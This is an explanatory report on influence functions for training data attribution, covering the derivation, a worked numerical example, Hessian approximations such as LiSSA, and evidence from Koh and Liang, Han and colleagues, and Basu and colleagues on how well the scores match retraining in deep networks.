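# Influence functions for explaining neural network predictions: the 2017 promise, the fragility findings and the revival for large language models

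## How an influence function estimates the effect of one training example

An influence function estimates how a trained model would have differed if one training example had been given slightly more or less weight. Computing the estimate requires the trained model and its training data, but no retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, mostly for small regression problems, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks to trace predictions back to the training data behind them. Influence functions are now among the best-known methods of training data attribution, which scores training examples by their contribution to a given model behaviour. Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the scores in large networks, and much of that disagreement stems from steps in the derivation that hold for simple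 models but fail for deep ones.

The method comes from robust statistics, the study of how much a few odd data points can distort an estimate. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), Frank Hampel treated an estimator, such as a sample mean, as a function of the whole data distribution and took its derivative, which measures how fast the estimate changes as one point gets slightly more weight. Koh and Liang point to a similar idea in the infinitesimal jackknife, which Jaeckel described in 1972. The ordinary jackknife recomputes an estimate once for each data point left out. The infinitesimal version reduces the point's weight only slightly, so calculus can replace the recomputing. Influence first came into everyday use in regression. A least-squares fit can depend more on the peculiarities of a few cases than on the overall relationship between the variables, and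 in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg wanted to help analysts find those cases and decide what to do about them. Koh and Liang cite their book *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) for the central formula. The problems of that period were tiny by present standards. One, for example, had 24 data points and ten parameters.

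### Leave-one-out retraining

Suppose a language model gives the wrong date for a battle. Asking which training examples caused this output is too vague, because every example affected the model during training and the output depends on all of those effects together. Leave-one-out retraining makes the question precise by removing one example, training again on the rest, and measuring how much the output changes. It remains the usual standard for judging influence scores. The output under investigation, or the test example that stands in for it, is called the query.

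Leave-one-out retraining takes one full training run per training example. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls this infeasible at the scale of large language models. Even for a model that trains in an hour, covering a million examples would take about 114 years of computing.

Even when computed exactly, leave-one-out retraining can also miss the effect of a group of examples. If a thousand documents state the same false date, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero even though together they are the whole reason the model repeats the date. Sindlinger and colleagues list this problem among the reasons some researchers now doubt that leave-one-out should be the target at all. Influence functions have the same problem because they are designed to approximate leave-one-out retraining.

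### The derivation

A model's parameters, written $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a high loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes curvature, which is how quickly the slopes change as the parameters change, so a valley in the loss has steep sides where curvature is high and a flat floor where it is near zero.

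Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

At the bottom of a smooth valley the ground is level, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$.

Now give one example $z$ some extra weight $\epsilon$. The quantity to minimise becomes $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$, and the bottom of the valley shifts to a new point $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where the ground is again level:

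$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Finding $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ exactly would mean retraining. But for a small $\epsilon$ it lies close to $\hat\theta$, so Koh and Liang expand the condition around the old parameters, keeping only first-order terms in the shift $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + \left[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\right]\Delta \approx 0.$$

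The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because the model was at its minimum. The term $\epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\,\Delta$ multiplies two small quantities together, so it goes as well. That leaves $H\Delta \approx -\epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. Solving for $\Delta$, dividing by $\epsilon$ and letting $\epsilon$ shrink to zero gives

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

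Giving a training example more weight moves the parameters in a direction that reduces the loss on that example. The inverse Hessian of the training loss determines how far they move, with larger changes in directions where the loss curves less.

Koh and Liang admit that this argument is not fully rigorous. *RelatIF* (2020) and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) give a cleaner derivation by applying the implicit function theorem to the level-ground condition. Under the right assumptions, the theorem guarantees that the minimum moves smoothly as $\epsilon$ changes, which the expansion above takes for granted. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) calls the map from $\epsilon$ to the new minimum the response function. The influence function is a straight-line approximation to this function at $\epsilon = 0$.

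One step remains, from the parameters to the query. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times the rate at which the parameters move:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The influence score is the estimated change in the loss on the test example per unit of extra weight on the training example. A negative score means that the training example is helpful, because giving it more weight would lower the test loss, and a positive score means that it is harmful. This report's figures follow this convention, which is Koh and Liang's. Much of the later literature, including Sindlinger and colleagues, drops the minus sign, so helpful examples have positive scores.

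Removing an example reduces its weight in the average from $1/n$ to zero, so the predicted effect of removal is the influence score times $-1/n$. Deng and colleagues write the same formula for any differentiable quantity that depends on the parameters, so the query doesn't have to be a loss.

In practice nobody writes out the Hessian, because a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. Koh and Liang instead estimate the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$ directly. This inverse-Hessian-vector product takes the most computation of any step, but it is needed only once per test example. Each training example can then be scored by computing its gradient and multiplying it by that product.

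### A worked example

The smallest possible model is a single number $\theta$. If we fit it to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 under half squared error, $L(x, \theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, the best fit is the mean, 4. The gradient for a data point $x$ is $\theta - x$, and the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so $H = 1$.

To estimate the effect of removing the 10, we start with its gradient at the fit, which is $4 - 10 = -6$, so extra weight on it moves $\theta$ at a rate of $+6$. Removing it means setting $\epsilon = -\tfrac{1}{4}$, so the predicted change is $6 \times (-\tfrac{1}{4}) = -1.5$, which takes $\theta$ from 4 to 2.5. The true value after removal is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2, a change of $-2$.

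Now add a query: a test value of 1. Its loss at the fit is $\tfrac{1}{2}(4-1)^2 = 4.5$ and its gradient is 3. The influence score of the 10 is $-3 \times 1 \times (-6) = +18$, so the 10 harms this prediction, and removing it should change the test loss by $18 \times (-\tfrac{1}{4}) = -4.5$. Retraining gives $\theta = 2$ and a test loss of 0.5, a true change of $-4$. The same arithmetic for every data point gives:

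| Data point removed | Predicted move of θ | True move of θ | Influence score | Predicted change in test loss | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | −9 | +2.25 | +3.50 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | −6 | +1.50 | +2.22 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | −3 | +0.75 | +1.06 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | +18 | −4.50 | −4.00 |

Every predicted move of $\theta$ is exactly three-quarters of the true one because the derivation dropped the term $\epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\,\Delta$. Deleting a data point also removes its share of the curvature, so the remaining loss has curvature $\tfrac{3}{4}$, but the formula uses 1. Dividing the predicted $-1.5$ by $\tfrac{3}{4}$ gives the correct $-2$. With a thousand data points instead of four, the prediction would fall short by a tenth of a percent.

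A second error arises because the formula extends the test loss in a straight line from its slope at $\theta = 4$, although the loss is curved. For the 10, the predicted move is too short, which makes the fall in test loss look too small, but ignoring the curve makes the fall look too large. These errors partly cancel, so the estimate is off by only 0.5. For the 1, 2 and 3, both errors lower the estimates, which are about a third too low.

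Errors of this kind grow when several examples are removed at once. Influence scores are additive, so the predicted effect of removing both the 3 and the 10 is $+0.25 - 1.5 = -1.25$. Refitting to the remaining examples, 1 and 2, gives 1.5, a change of $-2.5$, which is twice the prediction. Koh and Liang acknowledge that the method depends on the model not changing too much, and they leave the effect of whole subpopulations as an open question.

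Researchers usually use a correlation to measure how well the predicted changes match the true ones. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Spearman correlation applies the same measure to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the examples in each set. For the changes in test loss in the table, Pearson correlation is 0.99 and Spearman correlation is exactly 1, even though the estimate for removing the 1 is more than a third too small. A high correlation is therefore only weak evidence that the estimates are the right size, though it is good evidence that they identify which examples matter most.

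### What the inverse Hessian adds

The Hessian had no effect in that example because there was only one parameter and its curvature was 1. In general, replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix reduces the score to the dot product of two gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues test this version under the name gradient similarity. It is appealing because two examples that push the parameters in the same direction should help each other, and because it takes far less compute.

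The dot product of the test and training gradients treats all directions in parameter space as equally easy to move in. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The test gradient is (3, −1) and the training gradient is (1, 1). Their dot product is $3 - 1 = 2$, which counts the training example as helpful. Dividing each term by its curvature gives $0.03 - 1 = -0.97$, and the minus sign in the influence formula makes the score $+0.97$, which counts the example as harmful. The sign changes because the gradients agree only along the first parameter, which barely moves because moving it would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The second parameter moves more easily, so the disagreement there has more effect on the test loss.

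Koh and Liang found this reversal in real data, using a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of any two images is zero or more. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 therefore appears to help with a test 7, and every training 1 appears to harm. The full formula marked many of the training 7s as harmful. Theory supports the full formula here because logistic regression is convex.

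The size of the training gradient also affects the score. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient and therefore a small score, whatever its content, while a badly fitted example can dominate, as the 10 did. Deng and colleagues cite the criticism that influence functions rank confidently predicted training examples as unimportant.

Flat directions amplify errors in the gradient. A Hessian's eigenvalues are its curvature values along its principal directions, and *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) points out that influence grows along the directions where they are small. Dividing by a curvature of 0.001 multiplies the gradient, and any error in it, by a thousand.

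### The assumptions, and damping

The derivation assumes a twice-differentiable loss, a training loss that is strictly convex (a bowl with a single lowest point), and a model that sits exactly at that point. Strict convexity is slightly too weak, because a bowl can be flat at the bottom, as $x^4$ is, and then the Hessian has no inverse. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* requires strong convexity, which keeps the curvature above some positive number.

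Neural networks usually violate these conditions. Many use activation functions with a kink, where the second derivative does not exist, though this is probably the mildest violation. Training also tends to stop before the loss reaches a minimum, so $\nabla R$ is not zero and the derivation cannot validly drop it. The parameters would keep changing if training continued, regardless of which example was reweighted. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), the common practice is to use the final parameters in the formula in place of the optimal ones.

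The assumption that the loss is convex fails more badly. In many networks, one layer's weights can be scaled up and the next layer's scaled down without changing any output, so the training loss has directions with no curvature, where the formula divides by zero. In other directions the curvature can be negative. If it is −0.01, the formula moves the parameters by a hundred times the gradient, in a direction that increases the loss on the example that gained weight. A non-convex loss can also have many low points, so two leave-one-out runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that leave-one-out results are highly sensitive to this randomness, so some of the gap between an influence score and a retraining run may be noise in the retraining.

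The standard way to make the Hessian invertible is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every curvature value, replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ for a small convolutional network whose Hessian was not positive definite. With that value, the multiplier for a curvature of 10 barely changes, while the multiplier for a curvature of 0.001 falls from 1,000 to about 91, and a curvature of zero gets a finite multiplier of 100. If some curvatures are negative, $\lambda$ must be larger than the magnitude of the most negative one.

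Damping makes the score computable, but it also changes what the score measures, because it has the same effect as a penalty on moving the parameters from their current values. There is no clean rule for choosing $\lambda$. Deng and colleagues report that accuracy is sensitive to the choice, that too small a value can reduce accuracy significantly, and that tuning is hard without a ground truth to compare against. If $\lambda$ is much larger than the real curvature, $H + \lambda I$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the ranking of examples reverts to plain gradient similarity.

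## The 2017 case for explaining predictions through their training data

Koh and Liang knew that neural networks break the assumptions behind the formula, but argued that the estimates were still informative and addressed a question other explanation methods did not. Most of those methods in 2017 took the trained model as given. Some fitted a simpler model that imitated the network near the test example, and others altered the test example and recorded how the prediction changed. These methods can show which pixels or words a model relies on, but not how it came to rely on them. Koh and Liang looked for that explanation in the training data, since the model's parameters ultimately come from it. They asked how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing or slightly different. The paper won the Best Paper Award at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning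 (ICML).

The influence formula already covers a missing example. Changing an example $z$ into $z'$ amounts to taking its weight of $1/n$ away and giving it to $z'$, so the estimated move of the parameters is a difference between two influences:

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\left[\nabla L(z', \hat\theta) - \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)\right].$$

The data 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4. If the 10 is changed to a 4, the predicted change in the mean is $-\tfrac{1}{4}[0 - (-6)] = -1.5$. The new mean is 2.5, so the estimate is exact. It is exact here because the number of data points, and therefore the curvature, stays the same. The formula does not require $z'$ to be close to $z$, so it also applies to a replaced word or a corrected label.

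### Computing the scores without inverting the Hessian

To estimate the inverse-Hessian-vector product, Koh and Liang used only products with the Hessian itself. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector $v$ gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction of $v$:

$$Hv = \left.\frac{d}{dr}\nabla R(\hat\theta + rv)\right|_{r=0}.$$

One can approximate the product of the Hessian and a vector by computing the gradient at two nearby points and subtracting. *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994) gave an exact procedure that takes about as much computation as one gradient.

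The remaining problem is to compute a product with the inverse of $H$ using only products with $H$. Write $g$ for the gradient of the test loss. The vector $x = H^{-1}g$ lies at the bottom of the quadratic bowl $\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top Hx - g^\top x$, because the bowl's slope, $Hx - g$, is zero only there. The method of conjugate gradients descends this bowl in steps, each in a direction chosen so that it does not undo the progress of earlier steps. Each step takes one Hessian-vector product. An exact answer takes as many steps as the model has parameters. Far fewer usually give a good approximation, but each one requires a pass through the whole training set.

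Koh and Liang's faster alternative came from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, who had designed it to speed up the training of convex models. Koh and Liang called it stochastic estimation, but later papers generally use the original name, LiSSA. It rests on the matrix version of the geometric series,

$$H^{-1} = I + (I - H) + (I - H)^2 + \dots,$$

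which is valid when every curvature value is above 0 and no greater than 1. The procedure builds up the sum one term at a time:

1. Start with $x_0 = g$.
2. Draw a training example at random and multiply its own Hessian, $\nabla^2 L(z_j, \hat\theta)$, by the current $x_{j-1}$.
3. Set $x_j = g + x_{j-1} - \nabla^2 L(z_j, \hat\theta)\,x_{j-1}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles, after $t$ steps in all.
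5. Run the whole procedure $r$ times and average the results to reduce noise.

A single example can replace the whole training set in step 2 because its Hessian equals the full Hessian on average. Each step takes about as much computation as one example's gradient. For $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, scoring the training set against one query therefore takes on the order of $np + rtp$ operations, while direct inversion takes $np^2 + p^3$. If $rt$ is about $n$, the total computation is equivalent to a few passes over the data.

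The number of steps the recursion needs depends on the curvature. With one parameter, $g = 1$ and a curvature of 0.5, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which quickly approach the right answer of 2. If the curvature is 0.01, the right answer is 100, and after a hundred steps the recursion has only reached 64. The flat directions, where curvature is low, therefore converge slowest, even though they contribute most to influence. With a curvature of 3, the values swing more and more widely, from 1 to −1 to 3 to −5. Koh and Liang prevented this by scaling the loss down, and where they had no bound on the curvature, they tried different scales until the series converged.

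LiSSA turned out to be harder to run than this suggests. Agarwal and colleagues' accuracy guarantee requires averaging a number of runs that grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature, although one run was often enough in their experiments. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls the algorithm computationally expensive because accurate results often take thousands of iterations. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, proved that a suitable scale does not by itself guarantee convergence. Sampling noise can keep the recursion from converging if each step samples too little data.

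Their remedy is to measure the largest eigenvalue and the sum of the eigenvalues, then calculate the scale, batch size and number of steps from them. They did this for the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a substitute for the Hessian that has no negative curvature with the usual losses. The method needs only small batches, about 100 images for an image network with 11 million parameters and about 200 tokens for Mistral, a language model with 7 billion. Mistral also needed some 2,000 steps, even with heavy damping. Koh and Liang had already suggested sampling a small batch instead of one example when the model is not convex.

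### How well the estimates matched retraining

Koh and Liang began with logistic regression, where the theory holds. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 55,000 images and 7,840 parameters. For a test image the model misclassified, they took the 500 training images with the largest scores in either direction, removed them one at a time and retrained the model each time. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. LiSSA was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 steps, too few to sample every training image. A single run gave noisier scores but still found the most influential images.

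Koh and Liang also trained a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST. It had not converged after 500,000 iterations and needed damping of 0.01. They then removed the 100 most influential training images one at a time, each time continuing training from the learned parameters for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

That is a good result for a case where the theory fails, but it is the paper's only measured comparison with leave-one-out retraining for a neural network, and it is very narrow. The network had a third as many parameters as the logistic regression, while ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million. The test network's Hessian has fewer than seven million entries and is small enough to invert directly, so the test could not show how the approximations behave when direct inversion is impossible.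 Koh and Liang computed these scores with conjugate gradients and checked LiSSA against retraining only on the logistic regression. They kept the network small because retraining it repeatedly took a lot of computation, which is reasonable, but it leaves very little evidence for the claim about deep networks.

Two choices in the test also favoured the estimates. The first was to test the 100 most influential images, whose effects should be easiest to distinguish from noise. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested a similar small network and found a much worse match further down the ranking. The second was to retrain from the learned parameters (a warm start) instead of from a fresh initialisation (a cold start). *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* points out that a warm start is closer to what an influence function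 approximates.

Koh and Liang did have a theoretical argument for using parameters that have not converged. Suppose training stops while the average loss still has a gradient $g_0$. Giving $z$ extra weight $\epsilon$ and then taking one Newton step, which jumps to the bottom of the local quadratic approximation, moves the parameters by roughly

$$-H^{-1}g_0 - \epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

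The first term reflects unfinished training and is the same no matter which example gained weight. The second is the usual influence, so comparisons between examples should still hold. This only works near a minimum, where the quadratic approximation is good. Their network was perhaps close enough, since another 500,000 iterations lowered its training loss only from 0.14 to 0.12.

Koh and Liang also looked at losses with a kink, using a linear support vector machine, a classifier that tries to leave a wide margin between two classes. Its loss is zero for examples beyond the margin and rises in a straight line for the others. The formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing an example, because it relies on curvature, and a straight line has none, however near the example is to the kink. When they kept the trained weights but computed influence with a smoothed version of the loss, the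 correlation between predicted effects and those measured by retraining rose to 0.95. They suggested the same fix for neural networks with kinked activation functions but didn't test it on one, because their convolutional network used smooth activations.

### What Koh and Liang used the scores for

Much of the paper's appeal came from its four demonstrations. Two used logistic regression, and the other two used Inception v3, a leading image network of the time, with every layer frozen except the top one. Training only the top layer is equivalent to fitting a logistic regression to the frozen layers' features, so that problem is convex too. None of the demonstrations required influence scores over all the weights of a deep network.

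The first experiment compared Inception with a support vector machine on telling dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. The support vector machine used a kernel that measured the similarity between images from their raw pixels. Both models correctly classified the same picture of a fish, but the influence scores suggested they did so for different reasons. For the support vector machine, influence faded with distance in pixel space, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while nearby dogs mostly harmed it. Distance mattered much less for Inception. Its two most helpful training images had the same distinctive clownfish look as the test image, and some of the other helpful images were dogs. Koh and Liang concluded that Inception had picked up on what makes a clownfish recognisable, while the other model matched images superficially. This reading is plausible, but it relies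 on a person finding a pattern in the most influential images.

In the hospital case, Koh and Liang knew the cause of the model's errors because they had planted it. They used data on about 20,000 diabetic patients to train a logistic regression that predicted who would be readmitted within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been, leaving four, of whom three had been readmitted. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the coefficients would not have exposed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores for one misclassified child did expose it, because the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not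 been readmitted had a strongly negative score, meaning that this record helped, and the other three had strongly positive ones. The formula for altered inputs then pointed to the child feature as a large part of the reason for their influence. This is the most convincing of the demonstrations, though the fault was planted and severe.

For the third, they flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails in a spam dataset and simulated a person checking the most suspicious emails first. Without access to a test set, they scored each email's influence on its own loss, which approximates how badly the model would do on that email if it had not been trained on it. Checking emails in this order restored the model's accuracy faster than checking those with the highest training loss, and much faster than checking at random. The comparison with training loss matters most because training loss requires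 no extra computation.

The last demonstration concerned security. Koh and Liang altered training images in ways invisible to the eye, then retrained the top layer on the frozen Inception network. For each of the 591 test images the model had classified correctly, they tried altering one of the 1,800 training images, and this flipped the prediction in 335 cases (57%). Altering two training images flipped 77% of the predictions, and altering ten flipped all but one. Because the flips appeared in retrained models, they are evidence for the formula as well as a security warning. But they show only that the formula can find alterations that work, and provide little evidence that it ranks ordinary examples correctly.

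Koh and Liang cautioned that their estimates depend on the change being local. This leaves open many practical questions, such as how all the patients from one hospital affect a model. Later work tested influence functions by removing whole groups of examples.

### The method reaches language classifiers

Natural language processing was an obvious next field for influence functions. Researchers there often explained predictions with saliency maps, which highlight the input words that most affect the output. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) suspected that highlighting words works for tasks like judging whether a film review is positive, where single words often determine the answer, but fails when the answer depends on how words relate to each other. Their example of such a task was natural language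 inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

They used BERT, a pretrained language network with 12 layers, freezing the first eight and training the rest on 10,000 examples per task. The network was far larger than Koh and Liang's convolutional model, and the trained part was no longer convex. Even with these reductions, scoring the training set against one test input took about ten minutes on one GPU. They ran LiSSA for 2,500 steps with batches of eight and set the damping to 0.003 so that the recursion would converge in a reasonable time. Damping changes what the scores measure, so computing time partly determined what they estimated.

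To check the scores, Han and colleagues removed 10% of the training data at a time, retrained the model with five random seeds, and measured its confidence in the original predictions. Below, a supporting example is one whose score indicates that it strengthened the prediction, correct or not, and an opposing example is one whose score indicates that it weakened the prediction.

| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, sentiment | Change in confidence, inference |
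|---|---|---|
| Most supporting 10% | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Most opposing 10% | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| Scores nearest zero, 10% | −1.30% | +1.01% |
| Random 10% | −1.67% | +0.13% |

Han and colleagues concluded that influence functions behave reliably for BERT. Removing the supporting examples lowered confidence far more than removing a random tenth of the data, so those examples clearly matter. Removing the opposing examples had a weaker effect, just under two percentage points above random removal in both tasks. Because each removal took out a thousand examples at once, the test shows that the scores sort the data into broadly the right groups, but not that any individual score is accurate. Han and colleagues also did not test whether a ranking that takes less compute, such as gradient similarity, would do as well.

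As suspected, the two kinds of explanation were consistent for sentiment but not for inference. Training examples that contained the test input's most salient word tended to have more influence than other examples on sentiment predictions, but less on inference predictions.

The influential examples also suggested that the inference model was relying on word overlap instead of grammar. For one test pair, the model had to decide whether "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". It correctly answered yes, but the most influential training examples had nothing to do with managers or the passive voice. They were pairs of sentences that shared many words. Han and colleagues measured this pattern by fitting a curve to word overlap against influence, where a larger coefficient means more overlap among the most influential examples, whether their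 influence was positive or negative. The coefficient averaged about 0.0033 on test pairs built to have complete overlap and 0.00065 on ordinary ones. On the constructed pairs, it was almost the same whether the model answered yes or no, so overlap seemed to play a part even when the model answered no.

Han and colleagues wrote that a pattern among the top-ranked examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that a model exploits that pattern.

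## The case that the estimates are fragile in deep networks

Researchers who call influence functions fragile may mean that in deep networks the scores disagree with the results of retraining the model, or that someone can deliberately change the scores while the model and its predictions look much the same. These two complaints need different evidence, because a score's accuracy doesn't determine how easy it is to manipulate.

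Basu and colleagues argued that the estimates can be inaccurate in deep networks in a paper for the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations. Koh and Liang had compared their estimates with the results of retraining on only one neural network, a small one, so it was unclear which other networks would show the same agreement. Basu and colleagues started with a network whose Hessian they could invert exactly and worked up to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs.

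### A network small enough to compute exactly

Basu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of five units on the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The network had so few parameters that they did not need LiSSA, so its errors could not explain any mismatch between the estimates and the retraining results. They took the test flower with the highest loss and removed the most influential sixth of the training flowers one at a time. After each removal, they continued training from the learned parameters for 7,500 steps, an eighth of the original run.

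The accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters in the training loss. The Spearman correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. The Hessian of the network trained without weight decay had no inverse, so computing any scores required adding damping of 0.001.

Weight decay and damping have the same effect on the formula, since each adds a constant to every curvature value. But weight decay is also part of the loss that retraining minimises, so it restrains the parameters during retraining, while damping affects only the formula. In a flat direction, the damped formula can therefore predict a parameter change quite different from the one retraining produces. This explanation fits the measurements, in which the predicted size of the parameter changes was much further from the actual size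 without weight decay.

The estimates were less accurate in bigger networks. As the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 50, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, considerably so by the time the network had eight. The error was already present in the estimated parameter changes, before the formula's last step converts them to a change in test loss. When Basu and colleagues ranked the training flowers by how far removing each one moved the parameters, the predicted and actual rankings agreed less as depth increased, especially beyond five layers. Over the same range, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose steadily. Switching from the exact calculation to LiSSA reduced accuracy only a little, though the loss was larger in deeper networks.

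### Larger image networks

Basu and colleagues next tested a network nearly identical to Koh and Liang's small convolutional one. With weight decay, they reproduced Koh and Liang's good result for the 100 most influential training images, but the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for every test image.

They then compared six architectures on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and found the 40 most influential training images for each. They then removed each of these training images in turn and retrained from the learned parameters. The table gives the Spearman correlations for four of the six architectures. LeNet is an early convolutional network and has 44,000 parameters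 here. VGG13 has 13 layers and ResNet-50 has 50. The networks were trained with weight decay except in the two columns marked otherwise.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
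| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the correlation for the highest-loss image falls from 0.87 in the smallest network to 0.22 in the deepest. Basu and colleagues concluded that the estimates are fairly accurate in shallow networks such as the small CNN and LeNet, and often wrong in very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. This overstates the accuracy for LeNet, where the correlation for the median-loss MNIST image is only 0.29. The median-loss result matters because most predictions that someone might want explained are closer to the median than to the highest-loss one. Basu and colleagues also describe the drop from the highest-loss image to the median-loss one on CIFAR-10 as marginal for most networks, but the correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.46 in LeNet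 and from 0.36 to 0.09 in ResNet-50.

The results were even worse on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. With an 18-layer ResNet, correlations were poor for both high-loss and median-loss images across several initialisations.

On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 and picked two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster. They removed the 50 most influential training images for each, one at a time, and retrained for two more passes through the data, about 5% of the original training time. The Pearson and Spearman correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. Many of the top-ranked images still looked like sensible explanations. For the fox, they included a red wolf, a basenji and a dingo, but also an iguana and an African elephant. Someone who judged the method by those images would probably have rated it much more highly than the correlations justify.

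### Whether high curvature explains the errors

Basu and colleagues suggest that the estimates get worse with depth partly because deeper networks have higher curvature. With one more term than the first-order expansion behind the influence formula, the slope of the training loss after a move $\Delta$ is

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) \approx H\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla^3 R(\hat\theta)[\Delta, \Delta],$$

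and the formula keeps only $H\Delta$. If the discarded term is large, the predicted move is wrong, and so is every score that depends on it. On this view, a sharply curved loss makes the first-order expansion good over only a very short distance, and removing an example moves the parameters further than that.

Curvature and error rose together on Iris, which supports the claim. In one deeper network, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 substantially lowered the curvature and raised the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

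High curvature cannot fully explain the errors, though. In the earlier example of fitting one number to 1, 2, 3 and 10, multiplying the loss by 100 raises the curvature from 1 to 100 everywhere. It also makes the gradients 100 times larger, so the formula's prediction and its error stay the same. The discarded term contains the third derivative, which measures how fast the curvature changes and is zero for a steep bowl with constant curvature. The largest eigenvalue is therefore at best a symptom of the problem, perhaps because networks with very high curvature also tend to have curvature that changes quickly.

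The weight-decay experiment doesn't settle it either. Stronger weight decay lowered the highest curvature, but it also adds curvature to the flat directions, where the inverse Hessian magnifies errors most. Either change could have improved the correlation. Basu and colleagues are suitably cautious and claim only that curvature accounts for part of the decline.

### Weak points in the evidence

Each entry in the table above comes from one test image and 40 training images. With 40 pairs and no real relationship, the correlation would fall between about −0.31 and 0.31 in 95% of cases. Several entries for the deeper networks therefore can't be distinguished from zero or from each other. The difference between VGG13 and ResNet-50 on the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image (0.63 against 0.36) could also be due to chance, but the difference between the small CNN and ResNet-50 on MNIST is far too large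 for that.

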